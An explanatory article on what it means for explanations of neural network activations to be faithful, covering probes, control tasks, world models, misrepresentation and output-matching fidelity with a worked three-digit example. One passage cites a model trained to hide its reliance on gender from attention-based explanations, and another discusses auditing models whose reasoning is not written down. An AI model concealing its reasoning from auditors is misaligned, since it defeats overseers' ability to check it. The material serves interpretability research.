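# What faithfulness means for explanations of neural network internal representations

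## Activations, explanations and the standard of faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation of a neural network is true of that network, rather than merely convincing to the reader. Researchers look for it in many kinds of explanation. One kind interprets the numbers that a network computes between input and output, for instance by stating that a certain list of numbers in a driving system encodes the position of the car ahead. Such statements are easy to make but hard to check, and researchers have proposed standards for checking them that differ widely in strictness.

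### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network computes in stages called layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a fixed vector and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. It then passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The layer's output vector, called its *activation* and written h(x), changes with the input x.

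A large language model computes an activation, a vector of thousands of numbers, for every fragment of the text at every layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is an account for general readers of one tool for interpreting activations, published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It describes activations as the middle step of a process in which the model takes in words, turns them into long lists of numbers, and then produces words. Anyone who runs the network can print these lists, but several thousand decimals mean nothing to a reader.

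Researchers call an activation an *internal representation* when they think it carries information about a *world variable*, written z. A world variable is a property of the input or of the situation that produced the input, such as the position of a car, the tense of a verb or a running total.

### The parts of an explanation

To explain a representation is to state what it stands for and what the network does with it. Written out in full, such an explanation has three parts. An *explanation map*, written τ, assigns each activation a value of the world variable: given h(x) for one camera image, τ might return "two metres left of centre". (Papers also call it an alignment map or an abstraction map.) A rule, r, computes an output from that value, for example a steering angle. And a set of inputs, D, marks out where the author of the explanation means it to hold, perhaps daytime footage of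 motorways. If f(x) is the network's own output, the explanation gets the outputs right when

f(x) = r(τ(h(x))) for every x in D.

The equation does not establish whether the value τ returns matches the car's real position, or whether the network follows steps similar to those in the rule.

Without τ, the account of the car isn't tied to any particular numbers in the network. Without the rule, the explanation could be correct even if the network encoded the position but never used it to steer. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing systems, stresses this difference between what a model encodes and what it uses. It cites experiments in which language models encoded features, such as tense, that were irrelevant to the task. Without D, nobody can tell whether one night-time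 frame that doesn't fit the explanation refutes it or falls outside its scope.

Published definitions divide the job in similar ways. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, start with a simple algorithm that might account for the network's behaviour, then search for an alignment between the algorithm's variables and places in the network. The algorithm is the rule, and the alignment is, in effect, the map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes explanations as simplified stand-ins for the network, and requires a researcher to declare which questions the stand-in should answer, what forms it may take and how to measure its errors. These questions are broader than a set of inputs, since they can include what would happen if somebody changed an activation by hand.

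### A network that reads three digits

One example is a very small network that reads three digits, a, b and c, one after another. Each digit is 0, 1, 2 or 3, independently and with equal probability, so there are 64 possible inputs. The network outputs yes for the 20 inputs where a + b + c is at least 6 and no for the other 44.

A network that reads its input in sequence updates a vector, its *hidden state*, after each digit. The activation of interest, h(a, b), is the hidden state after b and before c. The network does not read a or b again, so h(a, b) must contain all the information about them that the final decision needs. In this network, it encodes the sum a + b. In the simplest version, it depends only on that sum, so (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) all produce the same hidden state.

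Suppose two researchers who do not know how the network works propose explanations of h(a, b). Both intend their explanations to hold on all 64 inputs.

In the *exact-sum explanation*, τ returns the sum itself, which has seven possible values, 0 to 6. The rule adds c to that value and gives yes if the result is at least 6.

In the *threshold explanation*, τ returns "high" if the sum is at least 4 and "low" otherwise. The rule gives yes if the value is high and c is 2 or 3, and no otherwise.

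| a + b | Pairs (a, b) | Number of pairs | Exact-sum value | Threshold value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | 1 | 0 | low |
| 1 | (0,1), (1,0) | 2 | 1 | low |
| 2 | (0,2), (1,1), (2,0) | 3 | 2 | low |
| 3 | (0,3), (1,2), (2,1), (3,0) | 4 | 3 | low |
| 4 | (1,3), (2,2), (3,1) | 3 | 4 | high |
| 5 | (2,3), (3,2) | 2 | 5 | high |
| 6 | (3,3) | 1 | 6 | high |

Geiger and colleagues introduce their method with a similar example, a network that adds three digits from 0 to 9, and the hypothesis that one location inside it encodes the sum of the first two. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies the same kind of task, with numbers from 1 to 10, in GPT-2 small, an early language model. It considers five states the model might be in, including three in which the model has added exactly two of the numbers and one in which it has added all three.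 Both networks have to produce the sum, whereas the three-digit network in the example here only has to produce yes or no, so a description coarser than the exact sum is at least worth proposing.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Either explanation would satisfy a casual reader. People who add three numbers usually add the first two and then the third, as in the exact-sum explanation, and the threshold explanation also seems sensible because 4 and 2 make 6. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard warning against accepting an explanation on these grounds. They distinguish *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reaches its output. They were writing about language-processing systems, but the distinction applies to any network.

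An explanation can have either property and entirely lack the other. Lyu and colleagues give two extreme examples. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation but would convince nobody of anything. A researcher could also ask people which features they would rely on for the task and present their answer as an account of the model, which would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. The first example has a counterpart for activations, in which τ returns the activation unchanged and the rule is the rest of the network. The equation above then holds on every input, but nobody has learned anything. A useful τ has to discard detail by giving some distinct activations the same value.

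Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human approval cannot serve as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Showing that people work better with an explanation does not establish its faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to the model. In fact, it highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresented what the model did.

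They also rule out scoring an explanation against the correct answers to the task, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do. An explanation can therefore be faithful to a network that performs badly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear model to imitate a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The linear model accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's predictions, but it predicted the actual costs less well than a linear model fitted directly to the data, with R² (the share of variance accounted for) of 0.67 against 0.78.

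Plausible explanations of activations are also easy to produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper describes a similar result with BERT, a well-known language model, after its weights were set at random. A simple classifier trained on the activations of this untrained network could still predict, with some success, whether a film review was favourable. The classifier was picking up real information, presumably traces of which words were in the review, but the network had never learned anything about sentiment. A researcher who reported that it "represents sentiment" would be describing a mechanism that does not exist.

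Faithfulness matters because people act on explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to place minimal attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still relying on gender, so anyone who took the attention weights as an explanation would have wrongly concluded that the model was unbiased. Developers now use explanations of activations to audit models before release. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview with a tool that turns activations into sentences, and warns that the sentences are sometimes wrong and that errors about the model's internal reasoning are harder to catch than others. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*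 that the need for such explanations is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less. An auditor who finds nothing alarming in a fluent but false account of an activation will trust the model more without having any better reason to.

### A matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg think that treating explanations as either faithful or unfaithful has led the field into a dead end. An explanation approximates the model's process, so it loses information, and by the pigeonhole principle the two will diverge on some inputs. A critic who looks for a counterexample will therefore find one. Researchers had been doing this for one method after another and concluding each time that the method was not faithful, which is of little use to anyone choosing between methods.

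The pigeonhole step is slightly incomplete. An explanation that loses information must treat some different inputs alike, but this causes an error only where the network treats them differently. Networks lose information too. The three-digit network, for example, reduces 64 inputs to two outputs. A simpler description without exceptions is therefore possible in principle, and for small networks it can be possible in practice. For large networks, the practical conclusion still looks right because counterexamples turned up so regularly.

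Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness instead, in one of two ways. The first is to grade by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. The second is to grade by region of the input space, so that a researcher can vouch for the explanations of some inputs without vouching for all. This second proposal is why D should be an explicit part of an explanation. An author can then openly trade scope against accuracy, by giving a smaller D or admitting a larger error within it. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the exact formula for the grades to others.

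### Faithfulness and fidelity

Several formulas for faithfulness now exist, and researchers have not agreed on terms. Lyu and colleagues list "fidelity" and "reliability" as other names for faithfulness. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected mathematical definitions from across the field. They also treat fidelity and faithfulness as one property, and report that what one researcher calls robustness another may call stability or even fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg use "fidelity" more narrowly, for how well an explanation that can itself make decisions mimics the model's decisions, and Eshbaugh uses it in much the same way.

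"Faithfulness" can mean different things in different papers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that the explanation predict the effects of deliberate changes to the model's state, within a stated tolerance, and that the model's training have covered changes of that sort.

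The choice of definition can determine which explanation is judged more faithful. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) took three published measures for explanations that single out important parts of an input, and showed that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a film review contains two phrases, either of which is enough to make a classifier call the review favourable, and an explanation picks out one of them. The explanation scores well on "sufficiency" because the classification stays the same when only that phrase is kept, but badly on "comprehensiveness" because it also stays the same when only that phrase is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues attribute such conflicts to choices that the general demand for faithfulness leaves open, rather than to measurement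 error. In their view, evaluators have to make those choices and defend them for the use at hand.

From here on, *faithfulness* is the general term for the degree to which an explanation is true of the network. *Minimal fidelity*, the weakest standard, requires only that the explanation reproduce the network's outputs within a stated error on a stated set of inputs. *Step-level faithfulness* also requires the explanation's intermediate states to match those of the network.

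## When an activation stands for something in the world

According to the exact-sum explanation, the hidden state of the three-digit network stands for a + b. The only evidence so far is a correlation between the state and the sum, and activations correlate with many things that nobody would say they stand for. Researchers have therefore also required that a person can read the world variable from the activation in a simple way, that the network uses it, and, on some accounts, that the activation can misrepresent it.

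### A model as a structure-preserving image

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) starts from the idea that a network models the world when its internal state contains a homomorphic image of the process that generates its data. A homomorphism is a map that preserves structure, meaning that performing an operation and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then performing the matching operation. For example, parity maps every whole number to "even" or "odd", and it preserves addition because the parities of two numbers determine the parity of their sum. Since 3 and 5 are both odd, 3 + 5 must be even.

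The exact sum is a homomorphic image of the process that feeds the three-digit network. That process adds digits to a list, one at a time. When the digit 2 arrives, the new sum is the old sum plus 2, so you can update the sum without knowing the earlier digits. "High" and "low" are not a homomorphic image of the process, because the current value and the next digit don't always determine the new value. After one digit the value is always low. If the next digit is 1, the value should become high if the first digit was 3 but stay low if it was 0.

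The formal definition is weaker than this idea, because Li and colleagues cover only the current state of the world and leave the effects of actions to later work. They begin with a world W, whose states w produce the network's inputs through an observation function α. For a driving system, w is the real road and α is the camera. A world model is then a space of values, M, with two functions leading into it. The first, φ, simplifies the world, for example by reducing the whole road to the position of one car. The second reads a value from the activation, so it is the explanation map τ. The two have to agree:

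φ(w) = τ(h(α(w))) for every state w.

In other words, measuring the car's position on the road gives the same answer as photographing the road, running the network up to the chosen layer and applying τ. Li and colleagues accept approximate agreement, and how close it must be depends on the context. They add that if the match is approximate, the world model may explain only part of the network's behaviour. Researchers found this in a network trained on the board game Othello. The network had an internal model of the board but also relied on brittle rules of thumb.

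With no limit on τ, the equation is trivial to satisfy. Anyone can pick a τ, define φ as whatever the right-hand side produces, and declare that the network contains a world model. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For τ, the class might be linear functions, the values of single neurons, or very small networks. For φ, it might be the functions that a person can understand. The class for φ is vague, but human labellers can often apply such a function even when nobody can write it down.

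### Ruling out trivial cases

A simple τ can exist for reasons that have little to do with the network. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function reads the same values directly from the input. This condition can be hard to meet. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain information about gender, capital cities and geography in roughly linear form, so a language model that encodes such facts may simply reflect those counts. Li and colleagues also cite a theorem by Floris Takens about systems that change over time. For a system with n dimensions, 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the full state. An activation that matches the full state may therefore only repeat information that was already in the input.

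The sum in the three-digit network fails this condition because a + b is a linear function of the digits. But the hidden state still encodes the sum, and the final decision depends on it. The condition tests whether the network did any interesting computation to form the representation, so an activation can fail it and still represent something.

Comparing linear functions of the input with linear functions of the activation can be unfair when the input and activation differ greatly in size. Li and colleagues suggest instead replacing the early layers with a random function and checking whether a simple τ still works. It does in the case of the sentiment labels that a classifier recovered from BERT with random weights.

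An *emergent* world model is one that no simple function can recover from the network's output. This condition excludes sentiment found in the middle layers of a network whose task is to report sentiment. The sum meets the condition because a yes or no output does not determine which of seven sums the network received. Finally, a world model is *local* if the equation holds only for some states of the world, which D specifies in the three-part explanation. Li and colleagues speculate that no one will find more than local models in general-purpose systems.

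### Reading an activation with a probe

Researchers usually find τ by training a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a world variable from activations. They run the network on many inputs for which they know z and store each activation with the input's value of z. They then fit the probe to some of these pairs, without changing the network, and measure its accuracy on the rest.

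A successful probe is evidence of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h).

Here H(z), the entropy, is the uncertainty about z in bits, and H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation h is known. The probe's expected cross-entropy loss (a standard measure of error for probabilistic predictions) is never smaller than H(z | h), so h carries at least H(z) minus that loss in information about z. The sum a + b has an entropy of about 2.66 bits. If a probe's expected loss were 0.5 bits, the hidden state would carry at least 2.16 bits about the sum.

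The same arithmetic shows that a hidden state can easily carry information about several things at once. In the simplest version of the network, the state also carries 0.95 bits about whether the sum is high or low, and 0.66 bits about the first digit alone, since a sum of 6, for instance, is possible only if a is 3. These figures don't establish that the state stands for the sum rather than for one of the other quantities.

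Another worry is that a flexible probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this using ELMo, a language model of the time. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo's training could not have organised its activations around those tags, so a probe could succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

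| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network (one hidden layer) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes performed about equally well on the real task, but the neural network probe could memorise random tags nearly as well as it could predict real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control also complicated comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because they can identify each word more easily from it.

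*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best model for the control task is therefore one that only memorises, so the task may be too unlike language to be a fair comparison. Researchers still use control tasks, but now tend to design them to test for the shortcut that worries them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes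 on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. The mean gap was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

A control task can rule out memorisation, but a probe with high selectivity may still have found another property that correlates with the target in the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore goes a little too far when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of probes finding correlated properties. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to detect whether statements were true and presented the result as a language model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed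 that the probes often picked up features that correlated with truth in the training set but did not generalise well beyond it.

### From decodable to used

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) holds that probing alone cannot show that a network uses the information it encodes. Li and colleagues illustrate why with an activation split into two blocks, where the later layers read only the second. A probe on the first block may recover the world variable perfectly, even though erasing that block would not change any output.

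To establish use, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output. Li and colleagues call a world model *causally complete* if its value alone determines what the network does next. Writing k for the layers after the activation, the condition is

k(h) = r(τ(h)).

For activations that real inputs produce, this is the earlier equation f(x) = r(τ(h(x))). Li and colleagues recommend testing it on other activations too. If it is tested only on activations from real inputs, the equation might hold just because the value of τ and the real cause of the output always occur together in the data.

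They do not expect anyone to find a complete world model in ChatGPT, so they also define a weaker condition, in which the value determines one aspect of the output. Their example is a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews and had a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron affected the text's sentiment without determining the next character. Later, more refined methods include interchange interventions, which swap parts of activations between inputs.

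In *The World Inside Neural Networks* (May 2026), for example, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a network on mountain car, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. The network received the current state and an action, accelerating left or right, and predicted the next image. Its encoder turned each image into an embedding, a vector of 64 numbers. When the researchers plotted the embeddings of images with the car in different places, the points formed a curve, and neighbouring points on the curve came from neighbouring positions on the hill.

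They then tested whether the network used this curve. They fitted a smooth one-dimensional curve to the points and replaced the network's activation with successive points along it. In the predicted images, the car moved smoothly up and down the hill. Next they moved the activation in a straight line from one position's embedding to another's, as most steering methods do. The output became garbled in places. Some straight paths also ran into a distant part of the curve, and the car "teleported" to the position represented there.

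A half circle shows why this happens. Suppose a network encodes a position as the point (cos θ, sin θ), with θ running from 0 to 180 degrees. The first coordinate always falls as θ grows, so it is enough to read off the position. But the straight line between the two ends passes through the centre of the circle, which is a full radius away from every state the network produces. A direction that is good for reading a variable can therefore be bad for changing it, because moving along it can create states the network never produces.

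The interactive version of the experiment displays blends of the 20 nearest neighbours of the steered point, as Goodfire explains in its caption. A blurred frame there means that no real state lies nearby, which is not quite the same as the network producing a blurred image. The experiment is also easy by the standards of Li and colleagues. The car's position is not emergent, since the network's output is itself a picture of the car. It may not be learned either, because a weighted sum of pixel values already gives the horizontal position if the car looks the same everywhere and the background is fixed. The experiment does support the claim that the network uses its representation of the car's position.

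Other work suggests that the pattern extends beyond one toy example. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found it in a video model and in language models on tasks with cyclic and sequential structure. Steering in a straight line left the region of natural activations and produced unnatural outputs. They also searched for interventions that would make behaviour change naturally, and the activations they found followed the curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026) built artificial data on surfaces of adjustable curvature and found that curved steering did better when the curvature was high. Goodfire accepts that straight steering works where a concept lies on a straight line.

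Given these results, the advice to test explanations on activations that no input produces is most useful close to the curve, where a wrong prediction counts against the explanation. Far from the curve, the later layers receive vectors unlike anything in training, so garbled output is weak evidence about what they do with ordinary ones.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Philosophers of mind have long asked what makes a state of the brain represent something. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned widely shared answers into three criteria for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property in her account if:

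- **Information:** the pattern bears information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property for some input.

The pattern here is the whole set of activations that the task's inputs produce. A single vector has no mutual information with anything, because mutual information depends on how two things vary together.

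Harding pairs each criterion with a test. The test for information is whether a probe succeeds. To test for use, a researcher removes the information about the property from the activation, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, in "The man with the children ___ at us", the model should prefer "waves" to "wave". If the model uses the subject's grammatical number, removing that information should make the two forms about equally likely. A drop in performance unrelated to grammatical number would not count, because it would suggest that the intervention had damaged something else.

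To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes a case where the model fails and changes the activation so that it encodes the true value. If the output improves in the expected way, the original activation misrepresented the property. Harding imagines a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because its activation encodes "waltzes" as a verb. If that diagnosis is right, changing the activation to encode "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

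The interventions are idealised, since a researcher can't check every property that should stay the same and doesn't know exactly how the later layers decode the activation. Harding's solution is to train several probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and to treat an experiment as stronger evidence the closer it comes to the ideal.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt the three criteria but test for misrepresentation in the opposite direction. They take an activation that contains the information, patch it into the activation for an input that lacks the property, and check whether the model now treats that input as having it. In the three-digit network, this could mean inserting the hidden state for (2, 2) while the network processes (0, 3). With c = 2, the network would then answer yes to a total of 5. This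 would show that a researcher can induce an error, whereas Harding's test would diagnose an error the network had made without intervention.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the third criterion, misrepresentation, and keeps more detailed versions of information and use. Harding wants correct representation to explain a model's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. Yetman replies that neither explains anything without the procedure that uses the representation. For example, a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map of Toronto that gets everything except the highways wrong, while a traveller who systematically misreads a perfect map will get lost. This is a good argument against treating every failure as misrepresentation, but we still need to say what a state stands for when something unusual causes it.

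### How a state can be wrong

The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* discusses a problem with the idea that a state stands for whatever it correlates with. Suppose somebody looks out of a window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. We would naturally say that a "horse" state has occurred in their brain by mistake. But if the state stands for whatever it correlates with, it stands for "horse, or cow at night", so it is correct. Any mistake can be explained away like this, by adding whatever caused the state to the list of things it stands for. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The dialogue applies it to interpretability, where most methods look for activations that occur when, and only when, a certain thing is present.

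Suppose a copy of the three-digit network works perfectly except that the pair (0, 3) produces the hidden state that normally goes with a sum of 4. One explanation is that this state stands for "the sum is 4" and is wrong for (0, 3). Another is that it stands for "the sum is 4, or the pair is (0, 3)" and is never wrong. The second explanation is better if we judge by correlation, because it fits every case.

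The dialogue's own reply appeals to function. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping blood helped ancestral hearts survive and be inherited. The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan developed this account for biological systems. For a network, training plays the role of evolution. If training shaped a state to occur when the sum is 4, the state stands for that sum, and is a malfunction when it occurs after (0, 3). An interpreter would then have to study both what training selected for and what the finished network does.

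The reply works for the faulty copy only if (0, 3) appeared in training and counted against the network there. If it never appeared, training did nothing to exclude it. One commenter makes the same point about cows, since perhaps no ancestor ever saw one at night. The commenter proposes looking at future selection instead, so that a response is a mistake if further learning would remove it. That handles the unseen pair, but it makes the meaning of a present state depend on training that may never happen. Another commenter doubts that selection acts on single components at all, because a network could recognise objects perfectly with enough detectors for "horse or night cow or submarine" in the right arrangement.

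Several commenters prefer to use consequences to decide what a representation stands for. A person who has mistaken a cow for a horse expects to see a horse when somebody turns on a light, and that expectation is false whatever the person's evolutionary history. In the faulty copy, the later layers add c to 4 after the pair (0, 3), as they do after (2, 2). With c = 2 the network answers yes, although the total is 5. This later processing fits "the sum is 4" and provides no evidence for the longer alternative. This reply seems the most useful for interpretability, because researchers can test it by intervening on the network they have. It still needs a standard for whether the final output is correct. The three-digit task provides one, but a language model trained to continue text may be predicting that text correctly when it writes that the earth is flat.

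Williams and colleagues point to another kind of theory, in which a state gets its content because a whole set of internal states corresponds to a whole domain, as the parts of a map correspond to a territory. The mountain-car curve is a natural candidate. On such a view, a state keeps its meaning even when the wrong thing causes it, because that meaning depends on its place among the other states. But structure alone can leave the content ambiguous. Seven states in a row match the sums from 0 to 6 equally well in either direction, so causes or uses have to determine which end state stands for 0 and which for 6.

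An apparent error in what an activation represents may come from the measuring tool. If a "cat" feature from a sparse autoencoder (a model that rebuilds activations from a few active components) also responds to raccoons, the autoencoder may have introduced the error, or later layers of the network may correct it. For some purposes, the error may not matter. Someone who only wants to predict the network can label the state "horse, or cow at night" and be right every time.

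### Truth about the network and truth about the world

"The network treats (0, 3) as summing to 4" is true of the faulty copy, even though the digits sum to 3. An explanation of an activation can aim to be accurate about the network or about what the activation stands for, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

Which target matters depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to predict what a model will do needs the value the model acts on, even when that value is wrong, while a scientist who wants to learn about the world from a network needs the value to be right. For example, Goodfire reports finding a previously unknown class of Alzheimer's biomarkers as a curve inside a network trained on epigenetic data, and whether that claim is true depends on facts about the disease.

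Ordinary probes can fail to distinguish the two, because researchers train them on the true values of the world variable. Suppose the state for (0, 3) in the faulty copy differed slightly from the other states for 4, but the later layers did not use the difference. A flexible enough probe could use it to output 3, which would be correct for the digits but would hide the network's mistake.

Eshbaugh measured how far the two targets can diverge, using simple models of a network's outputs rather than of its activations. His linearity score takes the linear function g that best imitates a network f and compares its errors with the variance of the network's predictions:

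λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

A score of 1 means g reproduces the network exactly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. In a first check, Eshbaugh trained a network on x·sin(x) with some noise. The network fitted the data well, with an R² of 0.98, but its score was −0.01, as expected, because no straight line resembles this function.

The insurance network scored 0.92, meaning that its linear imitation captured 92% of the variance in the network's predictions. On real costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.67 for the imitation and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data. The direct fit's advantage over the imitation is expected, because ordinary linear regression finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on its data. The imitation's larger shortfall against the network shows that the 8% of variance it missed included much of what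 made the network better than a linear model.

In a third experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices on the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested it on the lowest and highest tenths as well. The imitation's faithfulness score was about 0.65 at both middle and high incomes but fell to 0.289 at low incomes. Its typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting house prices was 0.199 larger than the network's at middle incomes. At high incomes its error was 0.086 smaller, so it predicted prices better than the network there without being more faithful to it.

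## Minimal fidelity, or matching only the network's outputs

Eshbaugh's linearity score depends only on how closely a linear model's outputs match a network's. It doesn't measure whether the network internally computes anything like a weighted sum. Much of the work on explanations relies on tests of this kind, partly because anyone who can run the network on a set of inputs can carry one out.

### A definition

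Let g(x) be the output that an explanation gives for the input x. For an explanation of an activation, g(x) = r(τ(h(x))). The explanation has minimal fidelity if

P(g(x) = f(x)) ≥ 1 − ε, for x drawn from D.

D is now a probability distribution over inputs rather than a set of them, so it also specifies how often each input occurs. With ε = 0, the condition becomes the earlier requirement that f(x) = r(τ(h(x))) for every x in D.

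The condition does not check the value that τ returns. The explanation would still pass if τ placed the car ahead two metres to the left whenever it was two metres to the right, and the rule compensated by steering the other way.

Exact equality is too strict when the outputs are probabilities or other continuous quantities. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) uses the average squared difference instead,

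E[(g(x) − f(x))²], for x drawn from D,

where f(x) is the probability that a classifier gives to one of two classes. Computing it takes the classifier's predictions but no access to its internals, and it does not compare those predictions with what really happened.

"Minimal fidelity" is not a settled technical term, and closely related ideas have several names. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "behavioural faithfulness" when an explanation and a model produce the same outputs, and "explanatory faithfulness" when they agree step by step. Other researchers use the term observational faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the comparison of outputs as "output faithfulness" and cites examples from as early as 1995. Subhash and colleagues call it approximation performance.

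### What the error, the inputs and the baseline contribute

The threshold explanation of the three-digit network gives yes only when a + b is at least 4 and c is at least 2. The network gives yes whenever the total is at least 6. For each value of c there are 16 pairs (a, b) to compare:

| c | Network gives yes when a + b is | Explanation gives yes when a + b is | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
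| 0 | 6 | never | 1 |
| 1 | at least 5 | never | 3 |
| 2 | at least 4 | at least 4 | 0 |
| 3 | at least 3 | at least 4 | 4 |

The explanation disagrees with the network on 8 of the 64 inputs and agrees on the other 87.5%. If every input is equally likely, it has minimal fidelity for any ε of 0.125 or more. The exact-sum explanation agrees with the network on all 64 inputs, so it has minimal fidelity even with ε = 0.

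A figure of 87.5% sounds good until you compare it with a *baseline*, the score of an explanation that takes no work. The network gives no on 44 inputs, so "it always says no" already agrees 68.75% of the time. One way to allow for this is to ask how much of the remaining gap the explanation closes:

(agreement − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.875 − 0.6875) / (1 − 0.6875) = 0.6.

In other words, the baseline gets 20 inputs wrong and the threshold explanation corrects 12 of them. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* calls the plain squared error a fidelity loss and reserves "skill score" for measures that need a reference predictor. Eshbaugh's linearity score is a skill score by this definition because it compares the linear model with the best constant prediction.

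The choice of D can matter even more. The threshold explanation is right on every input where c is 2 but wrong on eight other inputs. Reporting its fidelity on only one of these groups would give an accurate but misleading figure.

The explanation matches all 44 of the network's "no" answers but only 12 of its 20 "yes" answers. *Unifying VXAI* describes researchers who calculate fidelity separately for each class when one answer is much more common than the other. Here, that would give 100% for "no" and 60% for "yes."

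Matching outputs also requires deciding what counts as the output. *UFO* (2023) defines three levels of faithfulness for explanations of image classifiers. At the lowest level, the explanation only has to match the model's predicted class. At the middle level, it has to match the model's full set of scores on a sample of images, and at the highest, on all possible images. A developer looking for the cause of an error might well need the full scores, because two classifiers can both label a picture "cat" even if one scores "cat" far above "dog" and the other scores them almost equally.

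We can check every input to the three-digit network, but for larger networks we can only estimate ε from a sample. If an explanation agrees with a network on all of 3,000 randomly drawn inputs, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 0.1%, because at that rate a sample of this size has a 5% chance of containing no disagreements.

### Surrogates, reconstructions and circuits

The most direct use of the standard is for *surrogate models*. A researcher trains a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the network, and then presents the simple model as the explanation. Its fidelity on n test inputs is

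(number of inputs where g(x) = f(x)) / n.

A *local* surrogate only has to imitate the network near one input. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each, and fits a linear model that gives most weight to the copies closest to the original. D is then a neighbourhood of that input. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* points out that the distribution used to test agreement need not be the one that produced the training copies. A surrogate that matches the network well on the altered copies may therefore do worse on realistic inputs.

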